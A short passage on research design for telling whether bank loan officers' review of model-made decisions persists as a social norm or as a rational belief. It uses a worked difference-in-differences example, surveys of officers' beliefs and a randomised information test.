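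If a bank abolishes sign-off, its officers no longer have a choice to study, so the researcher should look at nearby lenders that still let their officers choose. Suppose officers at those lenders open 70% of files before they hear about the abolition and 55% afterward, while at similar lenders that haven't heard about it, the share falls from 70% to 66%. The news would then account for about 11 of the 15 points, if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

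If a bank drops sign-off because its model has improved, officers elsewhere who learn this may trust their own models more. The researcher should therefore ask these officers, before and after they hear the news, how many mistakes they think review catches, as well as what they think others do and approve of. If only their belief about mistakes changes, a decline in sign-off is a rational response to that belief and not evidence of a norm.

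Organisations that add sign-off can be used to test the reverse case. If a bank requires sign-off for two years and then makes it optional, officers may continue because they have come to expect it of one another. To distinguish this from habit, the bank could tell a random half of its branches how many officers elsewhere have continued and how many think officers should.

Officers at the same bank share managers and software and talk to each other, so a thousand officers at two banks provide much less evidence than a thousand spread over fifty banks. Researchers would probably have to combine data on changes at many organisations over several years, and would need to start measuring expectations before those changes happen.
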